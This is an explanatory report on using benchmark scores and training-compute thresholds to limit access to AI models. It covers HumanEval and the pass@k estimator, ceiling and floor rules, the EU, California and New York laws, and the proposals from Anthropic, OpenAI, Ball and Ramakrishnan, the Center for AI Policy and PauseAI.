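# Limiting access to AI models by benchmark score: accuracy, gaming, ageing and effects on competition

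## What is a capability threshold for access to an AI model?

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a rule begins to apply to an AI model. The measurement usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems and a fixed way of scoring answers. A rule about access imposes an access limit, which restricts who may use the model or obtain its weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy). Under such a rule, a developer may offer a model to anyone as long as it scores below the threshold.

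Capability thresholds began as company policy. Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024, published frameworks that tie stronger safety measures to particular abilities, for example in biology or hacking. Regulators had not yet used capability thresholds when Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. But in June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed US agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

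People define "capability threshold" differently. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined it for the 166 experts surveyed as a combination of model abilities and adequate safeguards, but noted that others use the term for abilities alone. This narrower meaning suits access rules better because it keeps the measurement separate from whatever the rule then requires.

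### The five parts of an access rule

An access rule needs a test, a cut-off, a testing procedure, someone to run the test, and a consequence for models that cross the cut-off. Two rules with the same test and cut-off can still treat the same model differently if another part differs.

The test determines which ability is measured, and the cut-off determines whether a score meets the threshold. Under the US order, outsiders can inspect neither. The benchmark is classified, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had not released the testing framework it finalized in August. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models towards the test, but it also prevents them from working out in advance whether a model will meet the threshold.

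The testing procedure includes the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools and computing time the model may use, and any extra training it gets before the test. Adjusting these to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. If a rule specifies a score but no procedure, whoever runs the test makes these choices.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three ways to decide which access tier a model belongs in. Developers can classify their own models, which is fast but lacks independent checking. Regulators can fix thresholds in law, which carries authority but tends to be slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body that certifies each classification against published tests. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues leaned the same way. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong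 disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statement that outside actors should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average, 1.56, and the statement that AI companies alone should set them had the lowest, −1.43. On average, the experts also mildly disagreed that governments alone should set thresholds (−0.42).

The US order comes close to that last option. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models the order covers, in consultation with other officials. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

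The US order is mildest in the consequence it attaches to its threshold. Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they work with the government to select those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. It therefore sets a capability threshold and a procedure for early access, but no binding limit on access.

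### Forms of access

A rule that limits access to a model has to specify which kind of access it restricts. Access is narrowest when a company uses the model only internally. The company can also offer a public hosted product, such as a chatbot, in which users type requests and read answers. A programming interface (API) lets customers send requests from their own software, and some APIs also let customers train the model further for their own purposes. Access is widest when the company publishes the model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, modify and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Midjourney's image generator among the hosted products, Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models with an API, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among the open-weight models.

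With most of these forms, a company can separately choose to restrict the model to vetted users. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) calls this gating. Gating works best on a hosted model, because the host can monitor use and revoke access. It works poorly on downloads, because an approved user can send the files to someone else. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered in hosted form. The company intended to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

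No one can recall a model's weights once they are public. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined people can still find the model elsewhere. Testing an open-weight model against a threshold is therefore useful only before release, whereas a company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to score above the threshold.

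Anthropic already vets some users without any statutory cut-off. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. An access rule could likewise restrict one kind of use and leave the rest of the model open to the public, or it could close off the whole model.

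### HumanEval and the pass rate

HumanEval, the best-known coding benchmark of the early 2020s, is a convenient example because its design is simple and public. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, together with Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python programming problems, some comparable to simple software interview questions. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of the code-sharing site GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problem sets.

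Each problem gives the model a function's name and inputs and a description of what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model writes the function. A computer then runs it, in isolation for safety, against a set of unit tests, which feed the function an input and compare the output with the right answer. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the prompt does not include them. Chen and colleagues scored answers this way because many different programs can do the same job correctly, so comparing an answer's text with a reference solution is misleading.

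One problem is to write a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts the odd numbers 5 and 7 in even positions. The largest Codex model wrote a correct function in 17% of its attempts. It succeeded in 90% of attempts on an easier problem, adding one to every number in a list, and in 0.5% on a harder one, reversing a scheme that scrambles text in groups of three letters.

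Results are usually summarised as pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with one attempt at each. Codex scored 28.8%, compared with 11.4% for GPT-J, an open-weight model of the time, and 0% for GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier general model. Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised Codex's score to 37.7%. Chen and colleagues wrote that a strong student who had just finished an introductory programming course should solve more of the problems than Codex did.

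Pass@k allows k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt passes. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved about 72% of the problems. The relevant figure for an access rule depends on the user in question. Pass@1 applies to someone who takes the first answer, while pass@100 applies to someone who is willing to generate a hundred programs and able to tell which of them works.

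Measuring pass@k by making exactly k attempts gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of samples, n = 200 per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated for each problem

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples in which every sample fails. Averaging the result over the problems gives pass@k.

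Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two of them pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts, and in C(3, 2) = 3 of them both attempts fail. The estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, which is 0.4 here.

A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.4 and calculate 1 − (1 − 0.4)^2 = 0.64. This is too low on average. The shortcut amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so that the same failure can come up twice. The formula of Chen and colleagues has no such bias, as a short calculation confirms. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then c follows a binomial distribution, and the expected value of the fraction is

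Σ [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)

summed over i from 0 to n−k. The three counting terms combine into C(n−k, i), which leaves (1−p)^k multiplied by the sum of all the probabilities in a binomial distribution with n−k trials. That sum is 1. The estimator therefore averages 1 − (1−p)^k, which is exactly the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

### The example rule

A hypothetical rule might allow developers to offer any model with a HumanEval pass@1 of 67% or more only to vetted users. The cut-off comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reports that GPT-4 scored 67.0% in March 2023 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 48.1%. With one attempt at each of the 164 problems, a model would be restricted if it solved 110 (67.1%) but not if it solved 109 (66.5%).

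The rule has three of the five parts: a test, a cut-off and a consequence. The consequence rules out publishing the weights of such a model, since nobody can vet the people who download it, but leaves the developer free to use the model internally. The rule doesn't specify a testing procedure or a tester, and both omissions matter. OpenAI obtained its 67.0% from the pre-trained base model, before the further training that made GPT-4 follow instructions, and without worked examples in the prompt. In another team's run, reported in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the same problems. OpenAI's own comparison table lists 65.8% for GPT-3.5 combined with CodeT, an add-on method, which is almost 18 points above GPT-3.5 alone and just short of the cut-off. A workable rule would have to specify which version of a model counts, and whether it counts with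 or without such aids.

A developer can estimate a model's benchmark score before it finishes training the model. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its HumanEval performance, extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The predictions were very accurate for the group of problems whose results OpenAI published in detail, and almost as accurate for most of the other groups. But they excluded the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Predictions this accurate can warn a developer that a model will score close to a threshold of 67%, but perhaps not whether it will score above or below it.

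### Ceiling rules and floor rules

The example rule is a ceiling rule, meaning that a high score on a test of ability triggers limits. Under a floor rule, a model must score well on a test of safety before the developer may release it.

China has a rule of the second type. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a draft national standard of May 2024 under which a chatbot should refuse more than 95% of the questions on a list that it "should refuse", most of them politically sensitive. Developers write the questions and run the tests themselves, and the authorities run their own tests before licensing a model. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but a Chinese compliance firm cited by Bit Wise says that provincial regulators often demand higher scores, and it advises its clients to show at least 97%. The final version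 took effect on November 1, 2025, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In a note on the translation, CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

Floor and ceiling rules create opposite incentives. Under a floor rule, the developer wants the highest score it can get and may train the model on the test questions or close copies of them. Under a ceiling rule, the developer benefits from a low score, which is easiest to get by testing without much effort. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a ceiling rule will restrict some models that are less capable than their scores suggest, and a floor rule will let through some that are less safe than they appear.

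A ceiling rule based on a benchmark like HumanEval gives developers a reason to score low, but they also have a reason to score high because they use such scores to advertise. OpenAI published GPT-4's 67.0% in a table that showed it ahead of its competitors. A developer subject to the example rule would want a high score to show customers and a lower one to show the regulator.

Many policies combine the two types. Under the company frameworks that Koessler and colleagues describe, a developer may proceed if the model's abilities fall below the threshold, or if they exceed it and adequate safety measures are in place. A developer whose model scores high on the ability test must therefore also show good results on a safeguards test, which gives it reason to aim for a low score on the first test and a high score on the second.

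### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A rule can be based on a model's ability or on other quantities. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold by what they measure, and give each a different purpose.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation at which a rule begins to apply. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Koessler and colleagues consider computation a very imperfect proxy for risk, but easy to measure and to forecast early. They would use it as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

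In their scheme, capability thresholds are the key trigger for additional safety measures. What a model can do is a better guide to the harm it might cause than the size of its training run. It is still a proxy, because the harm also depends on how many malicious people want to use the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use such thresholds. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for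 decisions in principle, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be used this way.

They advise using the risk threshold to help set the capability threshold. This means deciding how much risk is acceptable, working out how a model could contribute to the harm in question, and looking for the level of ability at which the risk would become too great. Decisions about actual models then rest mainly on tests of that ability. The 67% in the example rule is instead the score that one company published for one model. It was not derived from a risk threshold, and it does not link the ability to write short Python functions to any particular harm.

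## Why use test scores rather than training compute?

Regulators first used training compute to identify the most powerful AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the US government of any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU and several US states still use compute thresholds.

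Regulators care about training compute only as a proxy for risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the link as a chain of three correlations: more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting text), lower loss tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. None of these correlations is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. A test score measures ability directly, which avoids the errors in the first two links, but nobody can obtain one until there is a model to test.

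### Gaining ability without more training compute

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed FLOP threshold to work. Developers can get more ability from the same compute by removing duplicates and poor text from the training data, fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, or giving it tools. They can also use a better model design. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy summary of Hooker's essay, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind the rapid growth of large language models after 2017.

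Hooker cites pairs of models in which the smaller one performs better. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. This compares the models' size rather than their training compute. A common approximation puts training compute at six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token (word fragment) of training text. Falcon's developers trained its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained Llama-3 8B's 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The better model therefore took about a fifth of the compute, which still supports Hooker's point, although the gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters.

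Falcon is also the older model, by about seven months. The pair shows that developers get more ability per FLOP as time passes, but compute could still be a good guide to which models lead at any one moment. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute. Much of the disagreement is about what a rule is for. Compute may work well for finding the most advanced models of the day, but an access limit is usually meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, and a fixed compute threshold will miss more of these each year.

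Distillation makes this worse. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a small "student" model on the teacher's outputs. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the student can be nearly as capable as the teacher while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute of its original training.

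Developers can also have a model do more computation when someone uses it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers) to reason at length before answering. On many tasks, such a model performs better the longer it reasons. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that o1-mini, a far smaller version, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

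Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative, not experimental results. Ansari also compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them imposes any duty based on the computation a model uses when it is run.

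Dean Ball made an economic argument earlier, in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. US law regulates banks differently according to the capital they hold. This distorts some decisions, but companies generally want to grow, so few will shrink to escape a rule. Compute, however, is an expense that developers already try to cut, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

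Ball concludes that regulators face two bad options. They can raise the threshold as the largest models grow, but then smaller developers will soon reach the same abilities with less compute and escape the rule. Or they can leave it where it is and end up regulating much of the industry.

There is also no agreement on where to set a compute threshold. Hooker notes that no policy has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of proposed international AI agreements, lists four that would ban training above a set amount of compute. Their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

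### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is crude but consider it the best available way to pick out models for scrutiny. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same conclusion for much the same reasons in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Heim co-wrote both papers, so the second adds less support than an independent paper would.

One argument for using training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because they plan large runs well ahead and have to know how many chips they need. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP a week. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need at least 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 4,000 for three months. A regulator who has this estimate in advance can require good security from the first day of training, before anyone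 can steal the model.

Outsiders can also check compute without seeing the model, its training data or its design, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour and could confirm a developer's figure. Because compute costs money, a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, on rather optimistic assumptions about price.

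Heim and Koessler reply to the evasion argument that, with the same methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable. They regard better methods as natural progress, not evasion. That describes developers' motives fairly, but it does not answer Ball, because a model that falls below a threshold through better methods escapes the rule even if its developer wasn't trying to avoid it.

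Ability tests have few of these advantages. Pistillo and colleagues point out that small changes to a prompt can change the results, that evaluators have no standard method, and that outsiders need far more access to a model to check a test than to check a compute figure. Thorough tests are slow and expensive. A test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Developers also cannot reliably predict whether a model will cross a capability threshold. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval results were a partial exception, but they covered only one test of writing short programs.

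### What has changed since 2024

Reinforcement learning has made compute harder to count. When Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the initial run on a large body of text, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that everything after pre-training made up 10% to 20% of total compute, and many expected that share to rise.

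Lawmakers in the EU and California chose to count these later steps too, but other questions remain. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or count a failed run twice when it restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation used to run it might count as training. Few of these questions will change the result for a model far above or below the threshold. Heim and Koessler observe that the largest runs grow about fourfold each year, which makes exact accounting less important. Exact accounting matters most for developers who aim to finish just below the threshold.

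Cloud companies may be able to verify how much compute was used to train a model, but the public and most researchers still rely on guesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that it was not known whether OpenAI's o1 or o3 had crossed 10^26 FLOP. A few months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on outside analysts' estimates to state that only a few models exceeded that amount.

Heim and Koessler also expected that improvements after pre-training would not let a model overtake others with orders of magnitude more compute. OpenAI's small reasoning models are evidence against this, since o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the gap between them in FLOP is unclear. The same techniques also improve the largest models, so Heim and Koessler may still be right about how models rank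 by ability. But an access limit depends on what a model can do, whatever its rank, and on that question the evidence since 2024 favours their critics.

Extra computation at the time of use has limits of its own. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that gains level off until researchers find a way past the plateau, so a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Where the gains do continue, a model below a compute threshold could match those above it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, which its authors call imperfect:

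a · log(training compute) + b · log(compute at time of use)

The weights a and b determine how much each kind of computation counts. If they are equal, ten times more computation at the time of use counts as much as ten times more training. But the developer decides only the amount of training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it for as long as they can afford, so regulators cannot calculate a final value for the measure before release.

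Compute thresholds may also come to cover more than a handful of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. These are median projections, but they suggest that today's thresholds will miss small models with worrying abilities and cover many large ones that no longer stand out.

### Compute to select models, tests to decide

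Most of these problems matter less if crossing a compute threshold has mild consequences. Heim and Koessler recommend that a crude but easily obtained measure trigger light duties, and that burdensome restrictions depend on a more precise one. They would use compute to select models for testing and test results to decide what the developer must do. Pistillo and colleagues favour the same combination.

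A developer under such a system would estimate a model's compute before training it. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the developer would notify the regulator and protect the model against theft. The developer would then test the model for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine any further restrictions. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions before the tests, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Models below the threshold would be exempt from all these steps.

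Other regulation already works this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. Having that many users does not in itself show that a platform is harmful.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates rules that only require a company to register its model from rules that prevent developers from releasing models in certain ways, which call for careful analysis of costs and benefits. If a compute threshold wrongly covers a company under a registration rule, the company does some needless paperwork. An access limit is the second kind of rule, so compute alone is a weak basis for one.

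Transformer argues that testing every model, rather than using compute to select which ones to test, would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no serious risk, at a cost many startups could not afford. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous abilities bring a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for them. Selecting models by compute reduces this problem because a developer above the threshold has to run the tests whatever it expects to find. But the developer still benefits from a low score, so someone has to check how hard it tried to find dangerous abilities.

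The combination still misses dangerous models below the compute threshold, because no one tests them. Specialised biology models are the clearest example. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend much more on data quality. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That helps with one known type of model, but a regulator also needs some way to require tests of a general-purpose model that performs unexpectedly well for its size.

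### A model that both rules would get wrong

GPT-4 reaches both the EU's compute threshold and the test-score cut-off in the example rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts its training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold, and the example rule's cut-off is GPT-4's own score.

Suppose a government wants to keep a model away from the general public only if it would give an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. Transformer judged in 2024 that models of that time offered little more help with this than a Google search. If that is right, GPT-4 should remain open to everyone. An access limit at 10^25 FLOP would still restrict it because it took a lot of computation to train, and the example rule would restrict it because it writes good short Python functions. Neither training compute nor coding ability is much evidence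 of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Under the combined system, GPT-4's training compute would trigger a test of how much it helps with biological weapons, and the result would clear it for general use. This works only because the test measures the harm the regulator wants to prevent. If the regulator used HumanEval instead, GPT-4 would exceed the compute threshold, meet the score cut-off and be restricted.

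The opposite error, missing a dangerous model, is also possible. A developer might distil a later, more dangerous model into a student that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and keeps the teacher's knowledge of biology. A compute threshold of 10^25 would miss the student. The example rule would also miss it if it scored 60% on HumanEval, because HumanEval tests coding rather than biology. The combined system would miss it too, because a model below the compute threshold would not be given the biology test. Only a rule that allowed regulators to test models below that threshold would catch it.

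### Compute and revenue criteria in current law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the combined system. The developer of a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes and can apply the same requirements to a model below it with equivalent abilities or impact.

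California uses a higher compute threshold. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

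Legislators narrowed the bill to win over opponents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology sends the legislature recommended changes each year. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what the department must consider, including whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered. Outsiders can verify compute in theory, but in practice they can do so only if someone other than the developer has the records.

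*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but still lists which companies to cover among California's open design questions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the same revenue criterion of $500 million.

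| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue, for most duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
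| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Independent evaluation, with possible limits on release |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | None | More than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Left open |

None of the three laws sets a test score above which a developer must limit access to a model. They use compute to determine who must test and report, and leave most release decisions to the developer.

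### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter system in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Within six months of the law's enactment, each would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator, with access to its most capable models and unredacted risk reports.

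The framework offers several ways to give test results legal force. A government agency could act if a developer skipped the required evaluation, if the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further covered models, and in extreme cases could restrict access to models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go through the courts, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

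The last step in this combined system could be an access limit, but the deciding factor is an evaluator's overall judgement of risk, not a score. Anthropic says only that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. It also concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist, which supports Pistillo and colleagues' earlier complaint about the lack of standards.

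OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release. Both companies want outsiders to assess powerful models, but they disagree about what should happen when the outsiders find something alarming.

### Regulating developers instead of models

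Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their example statute would apply to any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on advanced AI research and development. It would cover the company's activities as a whole, regardless of how much compute went into each model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI resembles banking more than drug making. US law regulates medicines largely product by product, because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. Financial products change quickly, and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so much financial regulation applies to the institution. Some of AI's dangers do not come from any single model. An employee could sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government could steal a training method. Dozens of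 small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each falls below the compute threshold.

Spending is also easier to follow than FLOP. Companies at the forefront of AI change less quickly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can understand a budget. The drawback is that a company spending $900 million would escape the rule whatever model it had, even one distilled from a competitor's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some gaps of this kind in order to spare startups, and they do not rule out using model-based regulation alongside their own proposal.

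Regulators could use a company's research budget instead of training compute to choose who must run tests, but they would still need the test results to decide who gets access to a model. A company with a $1 billion research budget may offer both a small model that summarises emails and a large one that finds flaws in operating systems. A regulator cannot tell from the budget which of them the public may use.

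## Who has proposed or adopted such limits?

Two advocacy groups have proposed rules with a fixed cut-off on MMLU, a public benchmark that tests knowledge. Lawmakers in California and the EU wrote benchmarks into legal texts but did not specify a score. In June 2026 the US government ordered a secret benchmark of cyber abilities, and in the same month it restricted access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI without naming any score. None of these texts sets a cut-off on HumanEval, as the example rule does.

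### A licence at 70% on MMLU

The Center for AI Policy (2023), then a new advocacy group in Washington, proposed a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. A model would count as frontier AI, and so come under the authority, if it met any one of several criteria. One was a score of 70% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Others concerned the model's number of parameters, the cost of its training and the amount of text in its training data.

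When the center announced its plans on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, a reader asked why it had chosen 70%. The center pointed to Meta's Llama 2, the best open-weight model at the time, which scored 68.9%. Regulating weaker models would achieve little, because anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2 instead, but a stronger model might serve as the base for something dangerous. The center therefore set the cut-off just above Llama 2's score.

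A user called Bleys replied that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70% and were "laughably far from threats". GPT-4 had just reached 89%, with careful prompts and corrections for errors in the benchmark. Bleys thought it would not be surprising if Llama models passed 80% within six months. The largest version of Llama 3 scored 82% when Meta released it in April 2024, about eight months after Bleys's reply.

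The center replied to critics that the definition covered the models the authority would have legal power over, not the models it would forbid. It conceded that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. It had deliberately set the threshold well below the point of danger because nobody can predict a model's exact abilities before training. Developers of clearly harmless models would get a fast-track exemption, and the law would exempt open-weight models that were already public. The center also planned to add lower tiers in which developers would only have to report their models.

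This addresses the complaint that the law would ban harmless models, but not the complaint about the 70% cut-off. The center argued for 70% because it saw no point in regulating models weaker than one that anyone can download. If people could already download fine-tuned models that scored above 70%, the same reasoning called for a higher cut-off. The center accepted that it might have to raise the number before any law passed. Once a law passed, it wanted the government to be able to stop the best open-weight model from improving further, so the cut-off would have depended heavily on which models were public when the law took effect.

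Another critic searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and found 3,276 results. A further commenter argued that a regulator with thousands of applications would either examine each one and make itself hated, or approve them all without much thought. A fast track would reduce the work, but someone would still have to check that each model qualified.

The center had proposed to cover models trained on more than a trillion tokens of text. It dropped this criterion after critics pointed out that nearly every language model of the previous six months met it, but kept the benchmark.

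Bleys suggested a relative threshold instead. Each year, a government agency would choose the tests and set the cut-off as a percentage of the best models' performance. Such a rule would keep up with progress, but it would also release models from regulation without any change in what they can do. If the cut-off is 90% of the best score and the best model scores 80%, the rule covers every model at 72% or above. When the best score reaches 90%, the cut-off rises to 81%, and a model that scores 75% is no longer covered. Releasing that model makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, for example because defenders have had no time to prepare, but it makes less sense if the danger comes from the ability itself.

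### PauseAI and the level of GPT-4

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants governments to halt the training of more powerful models until developers know how to make them safe. An early version of its treaty proposal covered general AI models "expected to exceed a score of 86% on the MMLU benchmark". That threshold was roughly GPT-4's score, which OpenAI had reported as 86.4%.

The version that PauseAI (2024) published in October 2024 does not use an MMLU score. It covers any model with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or abilities "expected to exceed GPT-4". Nobody could train such a model unless they could guarantee its safety, which is much stricter than an access limit. An international agency would approve large training runs, as well as each deployment after independent experts had tested the model for dangerous abilities. PauseAI adds that tests alone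 are not enough.

This threshold applies before training, when a model's abilities cannot be measured, so a developer would have to forecast them and a regulator would have to judge the forecast. Naming GPT-4 instead of a score avoids dependence on a single benchmark, but does not settle how to treat a model that is better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at writing. The three criteria also fit together poorly. PauseAI's compute criterion is meant to identify models more powerful than GPT-4, but GPT-4 itself meets it by Belfield's estimate, which puts its training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

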